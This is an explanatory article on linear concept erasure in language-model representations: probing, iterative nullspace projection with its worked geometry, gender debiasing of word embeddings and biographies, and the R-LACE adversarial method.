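# Concept erasure by nullspace projection and linear adversarial methods as a test of necessity

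## What is concept erasure, and why is a probe not enough?

Concept erasure is a family of methods that edit the vectors inside a neural network so that a chosen concept, such as a word's part of speech or a person's gender, can no longer be predicted from them. The edit changes the rest of the vectors' content as little as possible. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced one such method, gives two reasons for doing this. The first is fairness, since a bank may want a loan classifier that cannot take an applicant's gender into account. The second is interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers can delete a concept from a network and watch how its behaviour changes.

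The bank only needs to keep the concept out of future decisions, but the researcher wants to learn whether the original network needed the concept. If the network does its job worse after the concept is erased, the researcher infers that it did. Whether that inference is sound depends on exactly what the edit removed, and most of the difficulty is in determining that.

### Representations, concepts and probes

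A language model turns each word of its input into a list of numbers, and each layer of the network replaces that list with a new one. The list at a given layer is the word's representation, written $h$. The standard version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words, uses 768 numbers per word at every layer. Individual numbers rarely have an obvious meaning, so researchers need an indirect way to find out what information the list contains.

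The usual way is a probe. The researcher picks a concept, $Z$, which is any labelled property of the input (noun or verb, past or present), freezes the network, and trains a separate classifier to predict $Z$ from $h$. A linear probe computes one score per label,

$$Wh + b,$$

where $W$ is a matrix with one row of weights for each label and $b$ is a constant, and it predicts the label with the highest score. With only two labels a single row $w$ is enough, and the sign of $w \cdot h + b$ decides. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the practice back to studies of word vectors in 2015.

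A probe's accuracy means little unless it is compared with at least chance accuracy (also called majority accuracy), the score a classifier would get by always guessing the most common label. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes on BERT that scored 92.3% for coarse parts of speech and 93.5% for named entities (people, places, organisations). Chance accuracy was 31.8% for parts of speech but 86.1% for named entities, because most words are not part of a name.

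Even when a probe scores far above chance, some of its accuracy may come from what the probe itself learned rather than from the representation. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word a random tag, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. On representations from the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags. The hidden layer made the probe much better at memorising but barely improved its accuracy on parts of speech, which is one reason researchers often prefer linear probes.

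### Directions, subspaces and projection

Linear erasure methods use the geometry of linear probes. The list of numbers $h$ can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in that space is a vector of length one, and the dot product $w \cdot h$ measures how far $h$ extends along the direction $w$. Several directions span a subspace, which contains every weighted sum of them. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows.

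The nullspace of a matrix $W$ is the set of vectors $x$ for which $Wx = 0$. If every representation lay in the nullspace of a probe's weights $W$, the probe's scores $Wx + b$ would always equal $b$, so it would give the same answer for every representation. Orthogonal projection moves each representation to the nearest point in the nullspace.

Two numbers per word are enough to see this happen. Suppose a probe for grammatical number has weights $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and no constant, and predicts "plural" when the score is positive. A plural noun has the representation $h = (2, 1)$ and a singular noun has $g = (1, -2)$. Their scores are

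$$w \cdot h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, \qquad w \cdot g = 0.6 - 1.6 = -1,$$

and the probe gets both right. The projection subtracts from each vector its own component along $w$:

$$h' = h - 2w = (0.8, -0.6), \qquad g' = g + w = (1.6, -1.2).$$

Both new vectors score exactly zero. In matrix form, this operation is multiplication by $P = I - ww^\top$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Applying $P$ a second time changes nothing. It projects the plane onto a line, so the rank drops from two to one. In a 300-dimensional space, the same operation would leave 299 dimensions.

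The old probe is now useless, but the two nouns are still different points, because $g'$ lies twice as far along the line as $h'$. A new probe trained on the projected vectors could use that difference. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a starker example, a representation that contains the same label twice, $h = (y, y)$. If the first probe uses the first coordinate, deleting that coordinate disables it, but a new probe recovers $y$ from the second coordinate with no loss. Trained networks behave similarly. Jiang removed the probe's direction from a small network that tracks whether a string of binary digits has contained an odd or even number of ones, then trained a new probe at the same layer. The original probe's accuracy was 0.987 before the edit, and the new probe's was 0.988 after it. A fall to chance accuracy is therefore evidence of erasure only when the failing probe was trained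 on the edited vectors.

### Gender in word embeddings

The first well-known erasure method had this problem. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) applied it to word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence. The word2vec algorithm had learned these vectors, each with 300 numbers, from Google News articles. Simple arithmetic on them produces the analogy in the title.

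To find gender in the space, they chose ten word pairs by hand (she and he, daughter and son, Mary and John, and so on) and took the difference between the two vectors in each pair. A principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, showed one direction dominating the ten differences. They called it $g$ and treated it as the gender direction. For each word $w$ that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", they computed

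$$w - (w \cdot g)\,g$$

and rescaled the result to length one. Words with gender in their definition, such as "queen", kept their gender component. A further step adjusted pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" would be equally close to both. Bolukbasi and colleagues credit Benjamin Schmidt with an independent and simpler proposal, to delete one dimension for every gender pair.

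After this edit no neutral word has any component along $g$, so a measure of bias based on $g$ will necessarily show success. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 1,000 words that had leaned most strongly male or female in the original space and grouped their edited vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original leaning 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 strongly leaning words recovered the original leaning of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3% before the edit.

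Gonen and Goldberg's explanation is that the projection barely changes the distances between neutral words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", so its gender association can be recovered from its neighbours. The clustering result suggests that this doesn't require a nonlinear classifier, since the algorithm they used (k-means with two clusters) always divides the space with a flat boundary, as a linear probe does.

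Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, confirmed on another set of embeddings, GloVe, that hand-chosen directions can miss much of the gender information. After they removed ten such directions, a linear classifier still identified the words' gender leaning with 80.7% accuracy. When they instead removed ten directions that their own method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), had learned from labelled data, accuracy was 54.4%.

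The same paper defines a stricter standard. It calls a set of representations guarded for a concept, with respect to a family of classifiers, if no classifier in that family can predict the concept better than by guessing the majority label. If the family is all linear classifiers, the representations are linearly guarded. This definition covers every probe in the family, including probes trained after the edit, so disabling one particular $w$ is not enough. Replacing every vector with zeros would guard every concept, but it would also destroy all the information the network uses. A useful method must guard the target concept while preserving the other information.

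### Readable and used information

Concept erasure is useful because a successful probe shows that a concept is readable from a network's vectors, but not whether later layers use it. The probe and the network are separate systems. As Belinkov points out, the network learned its own task first, and the probe was later trained on a different task using the network's frozen vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that the information the probe finds may simply be left over from earlier processing.

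Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether probes could detect a property that could not have helped a network do its task. They trained networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Some networks saw only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense. Tense never varied in that data, so it could not help a network choose between answers. They then probed these networks for tense, using separate sentences in which it did vary. In one typical design, the probe's accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Across four designs and three properties (tense, and the number of the subject and of the object), probes on the restricted networks scored between 72% and 83%, compared with 50% for chance.

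Much of this came from the networks' initial word vectors, which already contained tense and number. But when the word vectors started out random, the probes still scored between 61% and 71%, and the restricted and ordinary networks again scored about the same. Another test used artificial strings in which the correct answer depended only on the first letter, and the experimenters inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance. Networks with smaller representations retained less of this useless information, which suggests that a network with room to spare is under little pressure to discard anything.

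These were small recurrent and bag-of-words networks, and the probes had a hidden layer. Recent work on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model from Google, suggests that the result carries over to linear probes on modern language models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a linear probe for the truth of statements into features using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few learned components. Deleting features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's output flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Deleting an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. The rankings of features by importance to the probe and by importance to the output overlapped by only about 12%.

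A second recent case is less clear-cut. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to continue sequences of nested brackets. A linear probe could predict nesting depth from the representations with a correlation of about 0.67, yet deleting the subspace aligned with the probe did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking each closing bracket's attention to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. The networks may still use depth, because Jiang's objection applies to a zero drop as much as to a large one. Unless a newly trained probe also fails after the deletion, depth may remain in another form. Using a different intervention, Sharma and colleagues found that the depth and distance directions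 contribute to computing where the network attends.

All of these experiments go beyond probing by changing the representation and observing the effect on the network. Elazar and colleagues turned this into a general test, amnesic probing, which erases a concept and measures the change in the model's behaviour. If a network uses a concept for some task, removing the concept should make it worse at the task. *LEACE* states the underlying principle that a network's output cannot depend on a concept if its internal vectors contain no information about it. Linear guardedness only approximates that condition, since a deep network is not a linear classifier and may be able to use information that every linear probe misses.

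The test also requires measuring the model's behaviour, a step that is easy to skip. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that linear probes on five language models distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones with scores between 0.77 and 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing. Erasing a single direction reduced the scores to between 0.48 and 0.51, which the paper takes as "confirming necessity of the identified subspace". This drop in the probes' scores shows that the subspace was necessary for linear detection of correct answers, but the models might have gone on answering exactly as before.

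Ravichander and colleagues argue that if a model keeps its accuracy while a concept is suppressed, we can conclude that it did not need the concept for that task. They say a drop in accuracy does not show that the concept is important. The edit may have destroyed something else that the model was using.

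## How does iterative nullspace projection remove a concept?

Amnesic probing needs an edit that leaves the representations linearly guarded. Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues had introduced shortly before. INLP repeats the projection that removed grammatical number from two nouns in the previous section. After each projection, it trains a new probe on the edited vectors and projects out that probe's direction too, until a new probe fails.

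### The algorithm

The input is a set of representations with their labels $Z$. In each round, the researcher trains a linear probe to predict $Z$ from the current vectors, then projects every vector onto the nullspace of the probe's weights so that the probe can no longer predict $Z$. The next round trains a new probe on the projected vectors, and the rounds stop when a new probe scores no better than chance. The output is a single matrix $P$. Multiplying a representation $h$ by $P$ gives the erased version $Ph$. This requires no labels, so it also works on new inputs.

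For a concept with two labels, the projection is the same as for the two nouns, except that it divides by the squared length of the probe's weight vector $w$, since training rarely produces a vector of length exactly one:

$$P_w = I - \frac{ww^\top}{\lVert w \rVert^2}.$$

Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation*, applied this formula to the language models Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They wanted to separate the effect of an instruction, such as answering only in Chinese, from the rest of the prompt.

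Each round on a two-label concept removes one dimension. If the original vectors span $r$ dimensions, at least $r - n$ remain after $n$ rounds. With $k$ labels, the weight matrix has $k$ rows, so one round can remove up to $k$ dimensions. Elazar and colleagues count one lost dimension per label in every round. Running 22 rounds on 12 coarse parts of speech removed 264 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Running 18 rounds on 41 dependency labels, which mark grammatical relations such as subject and object, removed 738 and left only 30.

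The stopping rule varies. Elazar and colleagues stopped when the latest probe came within one percentage point of chance accuracy on held-out data. Ravfogel and colleagues set the number of rounds in advance, using 35 for word embeddings and 300 for BERT. Reaching chance can also require removing more directions than the researcher is willing to remove. When Jiang ran INLP on two pretrained models with 768-dimensional vectors and a limit of 256 directions, a linear probe could still predict the concept better than chance in 12 of 16 runs.

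Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues explain in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) why a single round leaves so much of the concept behind. The usual probe in INLP is a linear support vector machine (SVM), which places its boundary to make the gap between the two classes as wide as possible. The points nearest the gap determine the boundary, and points deep inside each class have little or no influence. Two classes may therefore produce the same boundary whether most of their points lie close to it or far to one side. In the second case, projecting out the SVM's direction can leave the bulk of one class well away from the bulk of the other, and the next probe will separate them again. If an SVM separates the classes perfectly, the projection guarantees only that the next linear probe will make at least one mistake.

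### Why later rounds do not undo earlier ones

Repeated projection could go wrong if a later round restored what an earlier round had removed. Suppose the first probe has weights $w_1 = (1, 0)$, the second has $w_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and a word has the representation $h = (2, 1)$. The first projection gives $(0, 1)$. The second subtracts the component along $w_2$:

$$(0, 1) - 0.8\,(0.6, 0.8) = (-0.48, 0.36).$$

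The first coordinate was zero after the first round, but now it is $-0.48$, so the first probe's score depends on the word again.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that INLP avoids this problem for two-label concepts, because successive probes are orthogonal ($w_1 \cdot w_2 = 0$). The proof assumes that training starts from zero weights, minimises a convex loss (one whose every local minimum is also a global minimum), and uses stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly after each example. For a linear probe, every adjustment adds a multiple of a training vector to the weights. After the first round, all the training vectors lie in the nullspace of $w_1$, and so does any sum of their multiples. The second probe's weights are such a sum, so they are orthogonal to $w_1$. In the example, every training vector would have a first coordinate of zero, so training could produce a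 multiple of $(0, 1)$ but not $(0.6, 0.8)$.

The other properties follow from orthogonality. If both weight vectors have length one, the product of the two projections is

$$P_2P_1 = I - w_1w_1^\top - w_2w_2^\top + w_2(w_2^\top w_1)w_1^\top,$$

and the last term is zero. The order of the projections therefore makes no difference, since $P_2P_1 = P_1P_2$. Applying the product twice has the same effect as applying it once, because

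$$(P_2P_1)(P_2P_1) = P_2P_2P_1P_1 = P_2P_1.$$

The product is therefore also a projection, although products of projections generally are not. It maps every vector into the intersection of the two nullspaces and leaves vectors already there unchanged, so it projects onto that intersection. By the same argument, the final matrix $P$ after any number of rounds projects onto the intersection of all the nullspaces, so the probes from all rounds stay disabled.

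One round can distort the space only to a limited degree, because it shrinks the distance between two vectors by no more than the difference between their components along $w$. The two nouns from the previous section, $(2, 1)$ and $(1, -2)$, had components of 2 and $-1$ along the probe's direction, so the projection could have brought them closer by at most 3. It reduced the distance between them by about 2.16, from 3.16 to 1. Two vectors with equal components along $w$ stay exactly as far apart as before.

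Ravfogel and colleagues conclude from this that the projection affects only the parts of the vectors that encode the concept. That is true only if $w$ encodes nothing else. If a direction that predicts gender also helps to predict occupation, removing it removes both kinds of information. The losses also add up over many rounds, since the total squared distance lost is the sum of the squared differences along all the directions removed.

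The released code does not multiply the projections together, because small rounding errors would accumulate over hundreds of multiplications. Instead it uses a formula from the mathematician Adi Ben-Israel. The row space of a probe's weight matrix $W_i$ contains every weighted sum of its rows. If $R_i$ is the orthogonal projection onto that row space, then

$$N(W_1) \cap \dots \cap N(W_n) = N(R_1 + \dots + R_n),$$

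where $N$ stands for the nullspace. To see why, take any vector $h$ and compute

$$h \cdot (R_1 + \dots + R_n)h = \lVert R_1h \rVert^2 + \dots + \lVert R_nh \rVert^2.$$

A sum of squares is zero only when every term is zero. A vector in the nullspace of the sum therefore has no component along any row of any probe, so it lies in every probe's nullspace. After each round, the code adds the new $R_i$ to the sum and recomputes $P$.

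The formula also gives a valid projection onto the intersection even when the probes are not orthogonal, for instance because the training software did not start from zero weights. In the example with $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, the only point in both nullspaces is the origin. The formula sends $h$ to $(0, 0)$, whereas multiplying the projections gave $(-0.48, 0.36)$.

### Gender in GloVe embeddings

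Ravfogel and colleagues first tested INLP on GloVe embeddings of the 150,000 most common words. They labeled words by their position along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", taking the 7,500 most male, the 7,500 most female, and 7,500 roughly neutral words. They ran 35 rounds of INLP with a linear SVM. Before the edit, an SVM separated male from female words with 100% accuracy, as expected, since the labels came from position along a single direction. After the edit, its accuracy was 49.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

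Deleting the "he" minus "she" direction is not enough, even though it defined the labels, because other directions correlate with it and a new probe can use them. In their blog post *Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP)*, Ravfogel and Elazar report that accuracy was still 98.7% after they removed three hand-chosen directions ("he" minus "she", "John" minus "Mary" and "father" minus "mother"). Removing just the first direction that INLP learned reduced it to 86%. INLP also outdid hand-chosen word pairs in the ten-direction comparison in the previous section.

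INLP also did much better on the kind of test that had revealed the earlier method's weakness. Ravfogel and colleagues grouped the 2,000 most male and 2,000 most female words into two clusters and measured how closely the clusters matched gender, on a scale where 0% means no relationship. The match fell from 100% to 0.31%. However, a word's neighbours still revealed much about its original gender leaning. Across a list of professions, the correlation between a word's original leaning and the share of its 100 nearest neighbours with a particular gender leaning fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. A nonlinear probe also recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, although INLP was not designed to prevent that.

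The edit also affected ordinary words. Ravfogel and colleagues listed the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words before and after INLP and saw little damage. In a typical change, "order" gained the neighbour "ordered" and lost "purchase". Names changed more. The nearest neighbour of "Robert" went from "Richard" to "Pattinson", and that of "Sophia" from "Anna" to "Hagia". Haghighatkhah and colleagues counted the changes and found that INLP had replaced 43 of the 120 neighbours of the random words and 56 of the 66 neighbours of the names.

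Their replication also suggests that the task needed fewer than 35 rounds. Accuracy on male and female words fell to 50.5% after 14 rounds. With neutral words as a third class, where guessing gives 33.3%, accuracy fell to 34.9% after 12. Ravfogel and Elazar write that accuracy became random only after 35 directions, but in these results linear probes were already close to chance for more than half of the rounds.

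The extra rounds still changed the embeddings. SimLex-999 is a standard test that correlates the similarity of word vectors with human judgements of word similarity. INLP raised the correlation from 0.373 to 0.489, even though it discards information. Ravfogel and colleagues guessed that the vectors had contained a gender component that people ignore when judging similarity. To test this, Haghighatkhah and colleagues stopped INLP after 8 rounds and then removed 27 random directions. The average correlation over 500 runs was 0.486, almost the same as with full INLP. Removing 35 random directions without INLP gave 0.447. Most of the improvement therefore came from reducing the number of dimensions and had little to do with gender.

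### Gender and occupation in biographies

The second main experiment tested whether INLP could make a classifier fairer. The data came from *Bias in Bios* (2019), for which De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues searched a large archive of web pages for text that began with a name followed by a phrase such as "is a nurse". They collected 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers, and inferred each person's gender from the pronouns. The classifier had to predict each person's occupation from the biography without its opening sentence.

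They measured bias with the true-positive-rate gap. The true positive rate for women surgeons is the share of women surgeons whom the classifier correctly identifies as surgeons. For an occupation $y$, the gap is

$$\mathrm{Gap}_y = P(\hat{Y} = y \mid \text{woman}, Y = y) - P(\hat{Y} = y \mid \text{man}, Y = y),$$

where $Y$ is the true occupation and $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction. One of their classifiers identified 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female surgeons, a gap of $-0.165$. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those the classifier identified correctly. A recruiter who relied on it would make an existing imbalance worse.

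De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". This reduced the gaps, but a neural network could still predict gender from the remaining text with 68.2% accuracy on balanced data, because the text still contained words such as "husband" and "women".

Ravfogel and colleagues kept the names and pronouns in the text and applied INLP to the vectors. For BERT, they used the final-layer vector of a marker at the start of each biography. They ran 300 rounds, each with a new SVM, then retrained the occupation classifier on the projected vectors. They also modified INLP by training each SVM on biographies from a single, randomly chosen occupation, because gender might still be readable among nurses alone even if it was unreadable across the whole dataset.

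The table gives bias across the 28 occupations as a root mean square, so positive and negative gaps don't cancel out. It covers BERT and two simpler representations, one that counts the words in a biography and one that adds up their word vectors.

| Representation | Rounds | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100 | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
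| Summed word vectors | 150 | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT | 300 | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

For BERT, the gap roughly halved, while accuracy fell by 5.7 percentage points. The correlation between the gap and the share of women in each occupation fell from 0.883 to 0.470. With summed word vectors, it fell to 0.425, compared with the 0.71 that De-Arteaga and colleagues had obtained by deleting names and pronouns. Some gap remained in every case. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that hiding gender from a linear classifier does not in general guarantee equal true positive rates.

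The lost accuracy has at least two possible explanations. Many occupations are mostly male or mostly female, so gender may have helped the original classifier guess correctly. Or the 300 directions, out of BERT's 768, may have contained information about occupations that had nothing to do with gender. Ravfogel and colleagues did not remove 300 random directions for comparison, so the experiment cannot separate the two. And because they retrained the classifier after the edit, the result does not show whether the original one depended on gender.

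A more controlled experiment in the same paper shows how the loss of accuracy depends on the data. The task was to classify tweets as happy or sad, and the concept to erase was whether the writer used African American English or Standard American English. When both dialects were equally common in each class, INLP reduced accuracy from 76% to 75% and the gap from 0.19 to 0.16. In the most skewed version, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, and INLP reduced the gap from 0.45 to 0.15 but lowered accuracy from 84% to 67%. Stopping earlier would have avoided much of this loss, because the gap narrowed considerably over the first 180 rounds while accuracy barely changed.

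In *nullspace projection*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues released the edited GloVe vectors alongside the code and asked users not to treat the vectors as gender-neutral. They had used one fairly simple definition of gender association and a limited set of tests, so other biases probably remained.

### How many directions does gender occupy?

Ravfogel and colleagues concluded from these experiments that gender spans "dozens to hundreds" of orthogonal directions in the representations. If so, any test of whether a model needs gender information has to remove a large part of the representation space, and it will be hard to avoid deleting other information too.

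Some of the directions look like separate aspects of gender. For the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues listed the words closest to each of the first 15 directions that INLP found in the word vectors. The first direction had "he" and "his" at one end and "she" and "her" at the other. A later direction had "preschool" and "caregivers" at its female end. Others are harder to interpret. The male end of the fifth direction included the years 1935, 1955 and 1958, and the researchers could not tell whether such cases reflected subtle differences between men's and women's biographies or accidents of the data.

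The number of rounds may also reflect how INLP works more than how gender is encoded. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, show this with two independent random numbers, $S$ and $N$, and a label that depends only on whether $S$ is positive. If the representation is $(S, N)$, a least-squares probe uses the first coordinate, and one round of projection leaves only $N$, which is independent of the label. The representation $(S + N, N)$ contains the same information, since subtracting the second coordinate from the first recovers $S$. The best probe does that subtraction, so its weights point along $(1, -1)$. Projecting out that direction leaves a multiple of $S + 2N$, which still correlates with the label. INLP therefore needs a second round, which deletes everything that was left, including $N$. Removing only the first coordinate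 would have erased the label and kept $N$.

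## How does linear adversarial erasure find a smaller subspace?

Each round of INLP removes the direction that the current probe uses, but removing a different direction might hinder the next probe more. This is why INLP deleted two dimensions in the example from Jin and colleagues, where one would have been enough. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) proposed choosing the projection directly. The method fixes the number of directions to remove, $k$, and looks for the $k$ directions whose removal leaves the best linear predictor with the largest possible error.

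### The game

They set the problem up as a game between two players. A linear predictor chooses weights $w$ to minimise its error on the concept, and an adversary chooses a projection $P$ to maximise that error:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_k}\ \sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell\big(z_n,\ g^{-1}(w^\top P h_n)\big).$$

Here $h_n$ is the representation of the $n$-th of $N$ examples, and $z_n$ is its concept label. The set $\mathcal{P}_k$ contains every orthogonal projection that removes $k$ directions. The predictor computes the score $w^\top P h_n$ from the projected vector, and $g^{-1}$ turns the score into a prediction. In linear regression $g^{-1}$ leaves the score unchanged, and in logistic regression it converts the score into a probability. The loss $\ell$ measures how far the prediction is from the label.

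If $w$ were fixed, the adversary could make it useless by deleting only the direction $w$, but a new probe might then recover the concept. The solution therefore has to be an equilibrium, a pair $(w, P)$ in which neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. At an equilibrium, no other $w$ predicts the concept better from the projected vectors.

Ravfogel and colleagues recommend the smallest $k$ that achieves the maximum loss, since every further direction risks damaging the representation for no gain.

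### The solution for linear regression

With squared error as the loss, the game has an exact solution, and one direction is enough. Suppose the features and labels both have mean zero, and let

$$c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} z_n h_n$$

be the vector of covariances between each feature and the label. The optimal projection removes $c$:

$$P = I - \frac{cc^\top}{\lVert c \rVert^2}.$$

For any direction $u$, the covariance between $u \cdot h$ and the label is $u \cdot c$, so a direction is linearly informative about the label whenever it is not perpendicular to $c$. After the projection, this covariance becomes $u \cdot Pc$, which is zero because $Pc = 0$. No weighted sum of the projected features covaries with the label, so the best least-squares predictor has zero weights ($w = 0$) and its mean squared error equals the label's variance. No other projection can force a larger error, because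 $w = 0$ gives this same error under any projection.

The same reasoning explains why many perpendicular directions can each predict a concept even though removing one direction erases it. Each of them overlaps with $c$, and removing $c$ eliminates their covariance with the label.

INLP would instead remove the weights of the best regressor, which are

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}c,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features (assumed to be invertible). The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ accounts for correlations among the features. It usually turns $w$ away from $c$, and the two point the same way only when $c$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, for instance when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

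In Jin and colleagues' example, the representation is $(S + N, N)$ and the label is the sign of $S$. Only the first coordinate covaries with the label, so the vector $c$ points along $(1, 0)$, whereas the best regressor points along $(1, -1)$. A linear predictor explains about 64% of the label's variance before any edit and, by the formula they derive, about 13% after one INLP round. Removing $c$ instead would reduce this to zero.

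Regularisation narrows the difference. If training penalises large weights with strength $\lambda$, the regressor in this example points along $(1 + \lambda, -1)$, which approaches the direction of $c$ as $\lambda$ grows. How much one round of INLP removes therefore depends partly on $\lambda$, a training setting unrelated to the concept.

### When INLP is already optimal

INLP does find the best subspace for a different family of objectives, called Rayleigh quotients. These have the form

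$$\frac{w^\top A w}{w^\top w},$$

where $A$ is a symmetric matrix, and the predictor tries to make the ratio as large as possible. Its best choice is the eigenvector of $A$ with the largest eigenvalue. If the adversary may remove $k$ directions, it should remove the eigenvectors with the $k$ largest eigenvalues. The predictor is then left with the next eigenvector, and the value of the game is the eigenvalue $\lambda_{k+1}$.

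INLP reaches the same answer one step at a time. Its first round finds the top eigenvector and projects it out. The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular, so this leaves the others unchanged. The second round then finds the second eigenvector. After $k$ rounds, INLP has removed the top $k$ eigenvectors.

Partial least squares is a method of this kind. It finds the unit vector along which the component has the largest squared covariance with the label, which corresponds to $A = cc^\top$. The only eigenvector of this matrix with a nonzero eigenvalue is $c$, so a single round of INLP with this objective would remove all the covariance. INLP is therefore inefficient in regression because its probes minimise error instead of maximising covariance, not because it projects repeatedly.

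*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (2022) independently proposed spectral attribute removal (SAL), which projects out the directions that account for most of the covariance between the representations and the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues treat it as a special case of the Rayleigh-quotient game.

### R-LACE for classification

Most concepts in this literature are categories, so the natural predictor is a classifier. For two labels, coded 0 and 1, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, write out the logistic loss in full. With $s_n = w^\top P h_n$ for the score and $\sigma(s) = e^s/(1 + e^s)$ for the predicted probability of label 1, it is

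$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big[ z_n \log \sigma(s_n) + (1 - z_n)\log\big(1 - \sigma(s_n)\big) \Big].$$

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* gives no closed-form solution for this loss. The alternative is to adjust $w$ and $P$ in small steps, but this works poorly for $P$ because projection matrices do not form a convex set. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. For example, in two dimensions, one projection keeps only the first coordinate and another keeps only the second. Their average halves both coordinates. It is not a projection, because applying it a second time halves them again, while applying a projection a second time changes nothing.

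R-LACE, short for relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure, replaces the set of projections with a larger, convex set. When $P$ is a true projection, the part it removes, $R = I - P$, has $k$ eigenvalues equal to one and the rest equal to zero. The larger set, called the Fantope, allows $R$ to be any symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues lie between zero and one and add up to $k$. Such a matrix can remove half of one direction and half of another, so the algorithm can move continuously between projections.

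Training starts from a random predictor and a random matrix, and alternates between two kinds of update:

1. With the matrix fixed, it takes a gradient step on $w$ that lowers the loss.
2. With $w$ fixed, it takes a gradient step on the matrix that raises the loss, then moves the result to the nearest point of the Fantope.

The second update usually leaves the Fantope, because a gradient step doesn't keep the eigenvalues in range. To get back into it, the algorithm subtracts one constant from all the eigenvalues and clips them to lie between zero and one, choosing the constant so that they add up to $k$. For example, with $k = 1$ and eigenvalues of 1.3, 0.5 and 0.1, the constant is 0.4 and the new eigenvalues are 0.9, 0.1 and 0. After the last update, the algorithm rounds to a true projection, which removes the $k$ eigenvectors of $R$ with the largest eigenvalues and leaves the others unchanged.

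Rounding could undo the result if the final matrix were far from a projection. Ravfogel and colleagues checked this with $k = 6$ on GloVe embeddings and found six eigenvalues close to one and the rest close to zero. Convexity gives a reason to expect this. For a fixed $w$, the score is linear in the matrix and the logistic loss is convex in the score, so the loss is convex in the matrix. A convex function on the Fantope reaches its maximum at an extreme point, and the extreme points are the projections.

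The same fact makes the relaxed game harder to solve than the paper suggests. The objective is convex for both players, whereas the paper describes the game as convex–concave, an easier type in which the objective is convex for the minimising player and concave for the maximising player. Even in convex–concave games, alternating updates can circle the equilibrium without converging, and Ravfogel and colleagues did see the objective fail to converge smoothly.

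The predictor inside the game may lag behind the adversary, so "Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" tests the projection on newly trained predictors instead. The GloVe experiment ran for 50,000 iterations, pausing after every 1,000 to freeze the projection and train a new predictor until it converged. It kept the projection that gave the new predictor the highest loss.

### One direction in GloVe

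Ravfogel and colleagues first compared the methods on the male- and female-leaning GloVe words from the INLP experiments, leaving out the neutral words. They ran each method five times for every $k$ from 1 to 20. After R-LACE, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender was close to 50% at every $k$, including $k = 1$. After INLP, it was still above chance with 20 directions removed. INLP needed fewer directions in a replication by Haghighatkhah and colleagues, but it still had to remove more than a dozen to do what R-LACE did with one.

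This contradicts Ravfogel and colleagues' conclusion in *Null It Out* that gender occupies many directions. INLP can find many successful probes in a row even when removing one well-chosen direction would have made every later probe fail.

Removing one direction also weakened gender stereotypes in the embeddings. The Word Embedding Association Test can measure whether male names lie closer to mathematical words and female names closer to artistic ones. R-LACE reduced the effect size from 1.57 to 0.80, while one round of INLP reduced it to 1.10.

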